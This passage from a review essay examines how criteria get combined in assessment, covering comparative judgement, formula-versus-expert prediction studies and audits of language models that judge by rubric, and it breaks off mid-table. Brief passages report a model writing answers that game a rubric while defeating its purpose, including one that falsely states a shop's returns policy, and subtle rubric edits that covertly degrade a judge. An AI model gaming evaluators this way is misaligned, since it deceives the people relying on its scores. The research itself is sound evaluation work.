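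The results also depend on who the assessors are. Suppose the clinic asks its office staff which diabetes page is better. They may nearly all choose explanation B, because they don't know that its advice about the tablets is dangerous. Whitehouse and Pollitt found evidence that judges need to be teaching at the level of the work they are judging. Comparative judgement may need no training in the method, but it still relies on what assessors have learned elsewhere.

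Standard checks can even remove the best assessor. Jones and Davies describe a misfit statistic, which identifies assessors whose choices often conflict with the overall ranking, so that researchers can exclude them and recalculate the values. Such an assessor may be careless or interpret the question differently. If the one diabetes nurse among the office staff keeps rejecting pages with dangerous advice, the clinic could discard her choices.

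There is little evidence on whether comparative judgement gives correct results. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, note that the method is spreading to high-stakes tests despite relatively little research. *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods*, by researchers at Ofqual, covers the narrower task of keeping standards the same from one exam to another. Earlier work on this task had shown high reliability, but few studies had checked the results against established statistical methods.

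### Explanation and appeal

A quality value gives a student less guidance than a mark for a criterion, such as 3 out of 15 for sources, which shows what to improve. A value of −0.72 shows only that assessors tended to prefer other essays. The assessors could add comments, but 20 choices by different people may have 20 different reasons behind them, and the model combines only the choices. There may be no single reason for the final value to give the student.

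This matters most when a student can challenge a grade. According to Nagl, German law entitles candidates in professional exams to the essential reasons for their grade, and if a candidate raises a substantiated objection, the examiners themselves must reconsider it. With comparative judgement, each assessor would have to reconsider a choice between the candidate's script and another candidate's. Explaining that choice properly could mean showing the candidate the other script.

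A work's rank also depends on which other works it is ranked with. The same essay might come tenth one year and thirtieth the next. Schools can reduce this problem by including essays from earlier years and using their values to link the two scales. Somebody must still decide which value earns a pass, and the comparisons don't provide a reason for choosing one value over another.

Some of these losses come from asking assessors only for a preference, but they can also use written criteria while comparing. Nagl describes a study of four American law exams in which an LLM judge did about as well when it used the professor's rubric to compare answers as when it used the rubric to score them. Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics to guide comparisons rather than to calculate scores. A clinic could ask its nurses to check both pages for dangerous advice before choosing, and to write down what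 they found. A patient or a colleague could then dispute the finding about the tablets, even though no formula had produced the choice.

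## Prediction studies: combining criteria by formula or by expert judgement

When a marker's overall impression conflicts with the total of the scores, there is usually no way to find out which is right. Predictions, however, can be checked against outcomes. If a nurse and a formula both use a questionnaire to predict which patients will stop taking their tablets, the clinic can wait six months and count how often each was right. Researchers have run well over a hundred comparisons of this kind, which provide the strongest evidence for combining criteria by an explicit rule.

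### Meehl's comparison

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with formulas in predicting outcomes such as college grades and parole violations. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

Meehl distinguished collecting information from combining it. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), describe two ways of combining the same data. In the clinical method, a person thinks the data over informally, sometimes with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction. The data can include an interviewer's ratings, so a mechanical prediction may still depend on somebody's judgement of the inputs. Grove and Meehl call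 the mechanical method "objective", and it is objective in the sense that it is repeatable. The studies tested whether it was also correct more often than the clinical method.

### The meta-analyses

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate than clinical ones on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinical predictions were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. The two methods did about equally well in many of the studies, but even then there is a reason to use a formula, because it is usually cheaper to run than a panel of experts.

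*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared predictions by formula and by experts in hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. With one partial exception, the experts could see all the information used in the formula, and many knew more about the applicants. The table shows how closely each kind of prediction correlated with later outcomes.

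| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formula's correlation is more than 50 per cent higher than the experts', but the formula still accounts for only about 19 per cent of the variation between people (0.44²), compared with 8 per cent for the experts. The experts' figure in the last row comes from only 161 students, including a sample of 38 in which lecturers' ratings predicted better than the formula (a correlation of 0.74 against 0.54).

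A formula fitted to one group of people usually predicts less well for another group, because its weights partly reflect chance patterns in the first. When Kuncel and colleagues applied the strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not predict better than the formula for any of them.

### Why crude weights do well

Some formulas have no fitted weights to correct. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes calls a linear model proper if its weights are the ones that best predict the outcome, and improper otherwise. The simplest improper model gives every criterion the same weight.

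His best-known example is a rule that classifies couples as happy or unhappy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Harford (2026) reports in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued, so the rule classified 40 of 42 couples correctly. The sample is tiny, and the rule describes how couples felt at the time, not what happened to them later.

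Scores on different scales need converting to a common scale before they are added. Suppose the clinic scores its pages for accuracy out of 20, with an average of 14 and a standard deviation of 2, and for clarity out of 5, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For each criterion, subtracting the average from a page's score and dividing the result by the standard deviation gives the page's standard score.

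| | Accuracy | Clarity | Standard scores | Equal-weight total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page C | 16 | 2.5 | +1 and −1 | 0 |
| Page D | 15 | 3.5 | +0.5 and +1 | +1.5 |

The raw scores add up to 18.5 for both pages, but D scores higher once the two scales count equally. If accuracy counts three times as much as clarity, D still scores higher, by 2.5 to 2. C scores higher only if accuracy counts more than four times as much as clarity.

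More generally, the correlation between a total with weights a and b and an equal-weight total of the same two standard scores is:

correlation = (a + b)(1 + r) ÷ √[(a² + b² + 2abr)(2 + 2r)]

Here r is the correlation between the two criteria. Suppose the best possible formula would count accuracy three times as much as the other criterion. If r is 0.5, the equal-weight total correlates with the ideal one at 0.96. If the ideal total correlated with the outcome at 0.50, equal weights would lower that correlation only slightly, to 0.96 × 0.50 = 0.48. Errors in the weights matter more when the criteria are negatively correlated. With r at −0.5, the correlation between the two totals is only 0.76. As the formal analysis showed, weights can also decide which of two works ranks higher when each is better on a different criterion, even when they hardly change the ranking of a large set.

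A formula also applies its weights consistently. Kuncel and colleagues cite research showing that experts give the same information more weight for one candidate than for another, and that these variations seldom improve their predictions. Suppose a judge knows the ideal weights but applies them unevenly, so that her predictions correlate at only 0.8 with those the weights would give. If her deviations are unrelated to the outcome, her predictions correlate with the outcome at 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40, which is lower than the crude formula's correlation.

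Real data support this. In eight of the comparisons that Kuncel and colleagues list, the formula weighted every predictor equally. It predicted better than the experts in all eight, with an average correlation of 0.33 against 0.23. The eight are not fully independent, because some used the same people to predict two outcomes.

### Einhorn's pathologists

In most of these studies, the experts and the formula both use test scores and other records as well as human ratings, so the results reveal little about whether experts perceive things that others miss. Hillel Einhorn's "Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination" (1972) bears more directly on that question.

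Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. For each slide, they rated separate features of the tissue and then the overall severity of the disease. All the patients had since died, so Einhorn knew how long each had survived.

The overall ratings barely correlated with survival, and some correlations were in the wrong direction, with patients whose disease looked more severe living slightly longer. Einhorn then combined each pathologist's ratings of the separate features using multiple regression, which finds the weights that best predict an outcome. These formulas did predict survival, though only modestly.

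The feature ratings must therefore have contained information about survival that the pathologists failed to use in their overall verdicts. They could perceive relevant features without being able to combine them. A clinic that drew the same conclusion about its nurses would still ask them whether a page is frightening or unclear, but would use a formula to reach the verdict.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the pathologists. They rated severity, which may mean more than how soon a patient will die, while Einhorn chose the formula's weights using survival times. Their overall ratings might have improved if they had also learned how long hundreds of earlier patients survived. The study had no untrained raters, so although it seems very likely that reading a biopsy takes training, the results don't show how much training rating each feature required.

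### A rubric tested against sales

Researchers rarely put rubrics for language models through a test like Einhorn's. One exception is *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of business conversion rates that Chen, Han and colleagues describe in their survey of rubrics. It uses conversations from a Chinese matchmaking platform that sells subscriptions to parents seeking partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations between parents and human sales agents from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. Of these conversations, 25 had led to a payment.

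| Score | Correlation with payment |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing, or knowing when to press on or pause | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.14 |
| Remembering the conversation so far | 0.02 |
| Total with the original weights | 0.27 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.23 |
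| Total with revised weights | 0.35 |

The highest correlation between any of the criteria and the outcome was 0.37, which is moderate at best, although the survey says that some of them correlated "strongly". Only the first two criteria remained statistically significant after a correction for testing seven.

Equal weights did worst of the three totals here, but this need not contradict Dawes, whose argument applies to criteria that all have some bearing on the outcome. Cook quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's summary of the argument, which includes this condition. If a criterion correlates with payment at 0.37, averaging it equally with a second criterion that is unrelated to the first or to payment lowers the correlation to 0.37 ÷ √2 = 0.26. Choosing the wrong criteria can do more harm than getting the weights slightly wrong, as with the clinical checklists that ranked experienced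 doctors below students.

The revised weights gave pacing 40 per cent of the total and memory nothing. Chen, Liu and colleagues had chosen them after a pilot study of 14 other conversations, so testing them on the 60 was a partly independent check. They also fitted new weights to three-quarters of the 60 conversations at a time and tested them on the rest. In these tests, the fitted weights scored 0.29 on average, against 0.18 for equal weights, but each test used only 15 conversations and the results varied widely. The researchers didn't test whether chance could explain the difference between the original total and its best single criterion.

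Chen, Liu and colleagues argue that memory failed to predict payment because it doesn't matter to buyers, not because the model scored it badly. The study can't establish this, since it doesn't compare the model's scores with human scores of the same conversations. It also didn't collect an overall verdict from an experienced sales manager, so it shows which criteria predicted payment but not whether a formula predicts payment better than an expert. The researchers acknowledge that a parent who already wants to buy may make an agent's pacing look good.

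Payment is also a questionable measure of quality. Of the successful conversations the researchers examined, half showed a loss of trust after the purchase, and 43 per cent mentioned a refund. If the platform weights its rubric to predict payment, it may reward agents who pressure parents into subscriptions they regret.

### Rare facts

Meehl himself gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula. If a formula predicts with 90 per cent confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Experts may likewise notice a decisive fact so unusual that nobody put it in the formula.

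Experts would predict better than formulas if they overruled them only for facts like this. In practice they often predict no better, even when they have extra information, which suggests that they also overrule formulas for much weaker reasons. But averages over many cases are a poor guide to rare ones, because a fact that matters in one case in 500 barely changes a correlation, however much it matters to that patient.

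The clinic could use a formula for most pages and let a nurse reject a page if she writes down a fact that justifies the rejection. The fact would have to be one that any doctor can confirm, such as "It tells patients to stop their tablets." A nurse who says only "It doesn't feel right" may have noticed something real, but she couldn't reject the page on that basis. If the clinic safely tried out some of the rejected pages, it could later check whether patients did better or worse with them.

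### Work without an outcome

A formula's advantage can be tested only where there is an outcome to predict. Kuncel and colleagues point out that an organisation with too few cases to estimate weights for its criteria can take them from earlier research or from the pooled opinions of experts. A poetry competition could get a formula this way, but it would still have no way to find out whether the formula picks better poems, because sales and prizes depend on much besides quality. Whether a legal argument wins also depends partly on the facts, the opponent and the judge.

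The competition's organisers could use the average verdict of a large panel of critics as the outcome to be predicted. A formula might predict that average better than any one critic does, which would make the results more consistent but couldn't show that the panel was wrong.

Even in hiring and admissions, the outcome being predicted is often somebody's judgement. Supervisors' ratings measure job performance, and a grade point average is built from teachers' marks. Predicting these outcomes is still a useful test, because the judgements came later and, in the case of grades, usually from several people. But it shows that formulas are good at predicting other people's judgements, which is weaker than showing that formulas measure quality correctly.

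Unlike a higher test score, which almost never counts against an applicant, a feature of open-ended work may also improve one piece and weaken another. Kuncel and colleagues note that linear formulas remain accurate despite large errors in the weights as long as no weight changes from positive to negative, and they know of no hiring study in which one did. In Sibley's examples, though, regular metre makes one poem powerful and another monotonous. Crude weights should therefore work better for criteria such as accuracy and clarity, which nearly always count in a page's favour, than for sentence length or metre, which can count for or against it depending on the rest of the work.

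## Audits of language models that judge by rubric

The first widely used LLM judges had no rubric. In MT-Bench, a test Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, the judge gave one overall verdict on chatbot answers. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) reports that GPT-4's verdicts matched people's preferences more than 80 per cent of the time.

However, an overall verdict is hard to check. If GPT-4 had chosen explanation B, the clinic couldn't have told whether the model had failed to detect the mistake about the tablets or had detected it but given more weight to tone. A rubric judge is supposed to show which happened, because it gives a separate answer for each criterion.

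### One verdict, step by step

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric judge called RULERS that keeps a record of each step. Suppose the clinic uses RULERS to score explanation A from 1 to 5, after staff have scored 200 other pages by hand.

1. A model turns the rubric into a checklist, grouped under traits such as clarity, with rules for what counts as evidence on each item. The program then locks the checklist and uses the same one for every page.
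2. The program splits the page into short units such as sentences. For each item, the judge answers 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites the text it relied on. On "explains every medical term", it might answer 0 and cite the sentence containing "HbA1c".
3. The program checks where it can that the cited evidence follows the rules, for example that a quotation really comes from the page.
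4. It adds up the answers for each trait and divides by the maximum. If clarity has five items and the answers are 2, 2, 1, 0 and 2, the result is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7. On a scale from 1 to 5 that is 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.8, which rounds to 4.
5. An equation fitted to the 200 hand-scored pages combines the trait scores into a total. If that total is higher than 60 per cent of the totals for those pages, explanation A gets the score that stands 60 per cent of the way up the staff's own scores.

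The third step catches invented quotations but not bad judgement. A judge could correctly quote the sentence in explanation B about stopping the tablets and still mark the advice as safe. The quotation still helps a nurse who reviews the verdict, because she can see the mistake without rereading the whole page.

The last step is needed because models can be stricter or more lenient than people using the same rubric. The written criteria specify what the judge should look for, but the 200 examples determine what a 4 means. Human markers also depend on sample work to learn what the levels mean, as Jonsson and Svingby noted in their review of rubrics.

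On student essays, the weighted kappa between GPT-4o and human markers was 0.44 when GPT-4o scored directly from the rubric and 0.71 when it used RULERS. Hong and colleagues report that matching scores to the human scale doesn't explain all of the gain. The method didn't always help; when Llama-3.1-8B judged summaries, it reached 0.21 with RULERS and 0.26 with a simpler checklist. All the judge models in these tests date from 2024.

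### How well judges check a single criterion

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, is the best-known case for rubrics. It has about 5,000 health conversations, each with criteria written by physicians. A criterion might require the answer to name a particular drug and its dose. According to *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), HealthBench's developers reported that GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, matched physicians on all 34 criteria used for the comparison. Other researchers can test their own judges against the same physicians' judgements. *RubriX* (2026), for instance, uses 29,511 judgements of whether an answer met a HealthBench criterion, with labels from two to five physicians.

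Newer judges do well on other kinds of work too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) presents 2,458 human-labelled checks of single criteria on research reports and programming tasks. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the work met and on criteria it didn't, so guessing scores 50 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored 91 per cent on one kind of task and 89 per cent on the other. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 62 per cent on one of them, so results from judges like it are weak evidence about current ones.

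A judge that is 90 per cent accurate makes two mistakes on average in a rubric of twenty criteria. *RubricEval* (2026) reports that most of the four judges it examines had trouble with topic scope, format, general quality requirements, completion of the task and staying in character. Some of these criteria need little perception. A simple program could often check whether items are in the required order, for example, but GPT-4o was right about this only 61 per cent of the time. Staying in character is closer to what Sibley had in mind, because people who know the character well can disagree about borderline dialogue.

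*ProfBench* (2025), whose criteria require professional knowledge, shows a similar pattern. GPT-4.1 scored 79.8 out of 100 on criteria about extracting information, 74.4 on reasoning and 65.8 on style. The lower score for style may mean the model judges style poorly, or that the human labels for style are less consistent.

A judge can also check every criterion correctly and still miss what makes one answer better, as the lawyers' rubric scores in JudgmentBench suggested. Whether that happens depends on who chose the criteria.

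### Who writes the criteria

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about coding, science, safety and other subjects. Human experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Each judge then chose the better answer under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the experts' rubric. For five of the seven judges, the table gives the percentage of pairs on which each agreed with the human preference.

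| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

All seven judges did 22 to 28 percentage points better with the experts' criteria than with their own. The paper also calls this a "27%" gap, but the figure is in percentage points. DeepSeek rose from 57.8 to 84.9, a gain of 27 points, or 47 per cent.

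The gap was nearly as large for the newest models as for GPT-4o-mini. The same judges did much better once somebody told them what to look for, so the gap doesn't come mainly from a failure to perceive what is in an answer. In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3 per cent to one that asked for the rate.

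More criteria helped only when people had written them. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 75 per cent of the time with two of the experts' criteria and 85 per cent of the time with eight. Its accuracy stayed at about 57 per cent when more rubrics were generated automatically. Zhang and colleagues found that five automatic methods recovered between 26 and 54 per cent of the experts' criteria. Between 54 and 76 per cent of the automatic criteria matched none of the experts'. The researchers call these "hallucinations", though a criterion that no expert thought of could still be good.

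The size of the gain probably doesn't carry over to ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of answers likely to mislead a judge, such as ones where the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident. That is why some judges without a rubric did worse than guessing. The test also treats human preferences as correct, and criteria written by people are likely to fit those preferences better even if they aren't better criteria.

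Even with the experts' rubric, the best judges were wrong about 15 per cent of the time. In some of these cases, the judge saw the faults but went wrong in combining the criteria. In a programming task, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that answer B didn't provide one, then chose B because it explained the problem better. In another task, neither answer met both of two essential requirements, and the judge counted how many criteria each answer satisfied, much as some models did in TradeoffBench. Marking some criteria as essential and stating what happens when an answer fails them might have prevented these mistakes.

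A bad rubric can make a model's judgements less accurate than having no rubric. Chen and colleagues' survey cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues on JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons. GPT-4o chose the better answer 55.6 per cent of the time without a rubric and 42.9 per cent with rubrics that a model had generated by a simple method. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent.

GPT-4o is now old, and the RubricBench results were less discouraging. Every judge in that test became more accurate when it wrote its own rubric, though five of the seven improved by less than 5 points. The tests used different tasks and different ways of generating rubrics, so the better result isn't necessarily due to newer models. Chen and colleagues also cite a comparison in which models that reason before answering were about 10 points more accurate than those that don't, while adding a rubric improved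 accuracy only marginally and took more than eight times as much computation.

Rubrics written by people aren't necessarily the best. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares three kinds of rubric for research questions. Rubrics from the paper's own automatic method won 70 per cent of their matches, rubrics that a model wrote from its existing knowledge won 40 per cent, and rubrics written by people won 28 per cent. But these matches only compared rubrics with each other, and a winning rubric won't necessarily lead a judge to the right verdict.

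### Where agreement comes from

Song and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score writing by 32 language models on 100 tasks. They repeated the scoring at 11 levels of randomness in the judges' replies, for a total of 105,600 evaluations. Averaged over all the tasks, the judges' scores ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. On individual pieces of writing, the correlation between judges was only 0.72.

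The first figure is higher partly because errors cancel out over 100 tasks. The models also ranged from raw ones, which can produce incoherent text, to strong reasoning models, so they were easy to rank. A developer choosing between models can rely on the averages, but a clinic deciding whether to hand out one page needs the judges to agree about that page.

The researchers tested how much of the agreement came from the rubric by varying how much of it the judges shared, using writing by two of the models. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between judges was about 0.24. When the judges shared five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but each wrote its own criteria under them, the correlation rose to 0.62. Sharing one complete rubric raised it only to 0.63.

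Song and colleagues conclude that the structure of the rubric accounts for about 62 per cent of total agreement. They seem to have divided the rise of 0.38 by the 0.62 that the judges reached with shared headings, so the percentage is not how often the judges gave the same verdict. The size of the rise is also uncertain. For judges that wrote their own rubrics, this analysis gives correlations of 0.22 and 0.25 on two models' writing, while the paper's main comparison gives 0.43 and 0.53 on writing by the same two models.

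The researchers call much of the judges' agreement an illusion produced by shared rubrics. That seems too strong for the agreement that comes from shared headings. Diederich's essay readers disagreed partly because they cared about different qualities, and preventing that is one of the main reasons to have a rubric. The experiment suggests that a rubric produces agreement largely by fixing which features count, and that the detailed wording under each heading adds less. It can't show whether the judges assess those features correctly, because there were no human scores for comparison.

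In one of the paper's examples, a model had written an investment pitch for a company offering paid tutoring to schoolchildren in China. The judges praised its formatting and confident projections and scored it above 9 out of 10. None raised the problem that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. The researchers then had each judge write down its knowledge of the subject and its possible biases before composing a rubric and scoring the pitch. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1's to 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9. This suggests that at least two of the judges could apply relevant knowledge but didn't until the procedure required it.

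This procedure lowered the average correlation between judges by 0.22 for one model's writing and 0.14 for the other's. Song and colleagues argue that the judges had previously agreed because they all relied on surface features such as fluency and layout. The tutoring example fits that explanation, but the results by subject are hard to reconcile with such a large overall fall. The correlation rose by more than 0.20 for educational and academic writing and fell by only 0.06 for literature, with finance and politics in between.

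### Changing the words

Rewording a criterion without changing its meaning should not change the score a judge gives. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, tested this on rubrics from six automatic methods, all meant for many different requests. When they reworded the criteria, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was at most 0.70 for any method. The answers had not changed, so this instability comes from the wording and not from how hard the features are to see. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, is an older model.

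The method with the most stable scores also produced the most agreement between judges, but another method best predicted which answers people preferred. Roy and colleagues also had a model write answers meant to score highly on a criterion while defeating its purpose. Even against the most resistant set of rubrics, 30 per cent of these attempts succeeded. For instance, an answer might sound helpful and factual but falsely say that a shop accepts returns for 60 days when the limit is 30.

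Chen and colleagues describe other work with similar results. Weng and colleagues found that judges' verdicts changed with the wording of rubrics, and Lim and colleagues found the same for judges of safety. Ding and colleagues made small, natural-looking edits to rubrics while keeping the original criteria. The most effective edits lowered the judge's accuracy on a chosen subject by up to 27.9 per cent without hurting its results on standard benchmarks. A clinic that checks its judge on a general benchmark after editing the rubric could therefore miss a serious fault in how the judge marks diabetes pages.

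Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how well one could predict a model's verdicts without seeing the answers it judged. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, judge answers against criteria from HealthBench, and trained a second model to predict the verdicts from the text of each criterion alone. On criteria it hadn't seen in training, the second model's balanced accuracy was between 80 and 88 per cent, depending on which model had written the answers.

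Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so this is less worrying than it sounds. A teacher who knows a class well can predict that more pupils will fail the question on fractions than the one on addition, and that doesn't mean the marking is biased. Similarly, if most answers tell the patient to see a doctor but few give the correct starting dose, an unbiased judge will fail more answers on the dose.

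Bagaria and colleagues recognised this and ran two further tests. In the first, they kept the criterion and had a model write one answer that met it and one that violated it. The judge told them apart correctly in only 38 per cent of 493 pairs. It gave both answers the same verdict in 44 per cent, and in 18 per cent it passed the bad answer and failed the good one. This test bears on perception because the criterion's wording stayed the same and the judge missed a change in the answer. The researchers inspected the pairs, but a few may still have been faulty because another small model wrote them.

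In the second test they kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed in 17 per cent of cases for one model's answers and 32 per cent for another's. These figures are harder to interpret because nearly all the unchanged verdicts were "not met" both times, which can be correct. For example, an answer that mentions no dose meets neither "recommends 12.5 mg a day" nor "warns against 12.5 mg a day".

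Qwen2.5-7B is about the same size and age as the Llama model that scored 62 per cent at checking single criteria. A current judge would probably do much better on both tests, but the study didn't include one.

### Criteria that need local or expert knowledge

Williams and colleagues compared five LLM judges with six Rwandan clinicians. Both groups scored answers to community health workers' questions on 11 criteria, each from 1 to 5. Some of the answers came from models and some from other clinicians. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, a related paper, describes the six clinicians as senior doctors with at least three years' clinical experience.

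A model judge matched the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95 per cent probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude 4.1 Opus, the best judge, did so on four of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on eight. Combining several judges with carefully chosen weights raised the number of matches to five. These models are more than a year old. The test is also strict, because a criterion didn't count as a match if the evidence was inconclusive.

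The worst results were for potential demographic bias. The LLM judges gave almost every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw problems in some answers and disagreed about which. Williams and colleagues conclude that the models can't recognise such bias. But the models may have applied the phrase more narrowly than doctors in Rwanda do, which would be a problem of wording. The judges did better on whether an answer fit the local context, so they could assess some local matters. The researchers used simple prompts with no Rwandan guidelines or worked examples. Adding a definition and a few examples of biased answers would help to show which explanation is right.

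The clinicians were also an imperfect standard. The average kappa was 0.32 between two clinicians, compared with 0.53 between two LLM judges and 0.22 between an LLM judge and a clinician. The clinicians also gave higher ratings to answers by other clinicians, and it is unclear from the study whether they were biased or those answers were better in ways the models missed. Among the LLM judges, Claude and Gemini favoured longer answers much more strongly than the clinicians did, while GPT-5 favoured them as much as the clinicians did.

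The kind of criterion may largely explain why these results look so different from HealthBench's 34 matches out of 34. HealthBench's physicians wrote yes-or-no criteria for a particular conversation. A physician who writes "names the correct drug and dose" has already worked out what a good answer needs, whereas a judge scoring "potential for demographic bias" from 1 to 5 has to work that out itself. But the studies also differed in country, language and statistical test, so it isn't yet known how much the rubric contributed. Another medical study, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, also reports that a structured judge closely reproduced physicians' classifications of answers to patients' questions about their procedures. It recommends the judge for screening, but not as a replacement for physicians.

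Newer judges still have trouble with cultural knowledge. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) collected 103 prompts about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, with rubrics written by native speakers. Five recent models made 1,307 evaluations of answers that native speakers had also graded. GPT-5.4 came closest to the native speakers' scores. Its scores differed from theirs by 10 percentage points on average and were almost as often too high as too low. The other four judges were too lenient. All five were less accurate on cultural questions than on linguistic ones and had the most difficulty with criteria that depend on what native speakers take for granted.

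The rubric writers had tried to make such knowledge unnecessary. One of their rules required each criterion to contain the fact it tests, so "mentions the capital of Canada" becomes "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa". A judge who has never heard of Ottawa can apply the second version. This works for facts, names and lists, but less well for judging whether a phrase would sound rude to an older person in Baghdad, since the answer can depend on the rest of the conversation.

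The penalties provide the clearest evidence that wording isn't the whole problem. The expert read each answer and wrote a criterion describing every error in it, so the judge only had to confirm that the error was there. Lenient judges often failed to do even this. However, only one expert graded each answer, so a judge that disagreed may occasionally have been right. The test also couldn't detect a judge that sees errors everywhere, because every penalty described an error the expert had already found. A judge that confirmed them all without reading the answer would have agreed with the expert every time.

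## Models trained on expert judgements rather than given criteria

A developer can train a model on thousands of expert decisions instead of telling it what to look for. Polanyi thought people pass on tacit knowledge in much the same way. The clinic could have experienced nurses choose the better page in each of 5,000 pairs and train a model on their choices, without anyone writing down a reason. If the model then made the same choices as the nurses on new pages, it would have something like their trained perception, or at least imitate its results well.

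### How a reward model learns

The usual tool is a reward model, which gets its name because developers often use its scores as rewards when training other models. It starts as an ordinary language model. Developers add a final layer that turns the model's internal representation of a text into one number, r, and train it on pairs in which somebody preferred one work. For each pair they calculate a loss:

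loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(d) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

The σ term is the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred work wins. Suppose the model scores the nurses' choice at 1.2 and the other page at 0.2. The probability is then 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to lower the average loss.

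Comparative judgement uses the same formula but estimates a separate value for each essay from its comparisons, so it can't score an essay nobody has compared. A reward model calculates the value from the text, so it can also score new essays. Some newer reward models, called generative, read two works and write "A" or "B" to pick the better one, sometimes after writing a critique.

### Learning from Reddit votes

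*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories and vote on them. The story with more votes counted as better. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers used only pairs in which the newer story had won. The longer story won in 65 per cent of pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

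The best reward model, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, picked the winner in 78 per cent of 2,480 new pairs. A prompted Llama model of the same size picked the winner in 58 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge, in 73 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so a current prompted model might match the reward model.

Votes show what Reddit users like, which isn't the same as expert judgement. The trained model's advantage may partly come from having learned that audience's tastes. The researchers did try prompts that asked which story would get more votes on Reddit, but such prompts contain much less information about those tastes than 44,000 of the users' choices.

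A further test used stories from outside Reddit. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model selected the stories it ranked highest and lowest for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the highest-ranked story 57 per cent of the time and the lowest-ranked 41 per cent. This is a modest result, since the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

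### Learning from experts' edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a small model on expert judgements. Professional writers had edited AI-written paragraphs to remove clichés, overwrought prose and needless explanation, and the researchers treated each edited version as better than its draft. The training data were 1,000 such pairs, with a score from 1 to 10 for each paragraph. The researchers tested the model on five collections, and the table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the preferred text.

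| Pairs | Trained judge | AI-text detector | o3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with five examples |
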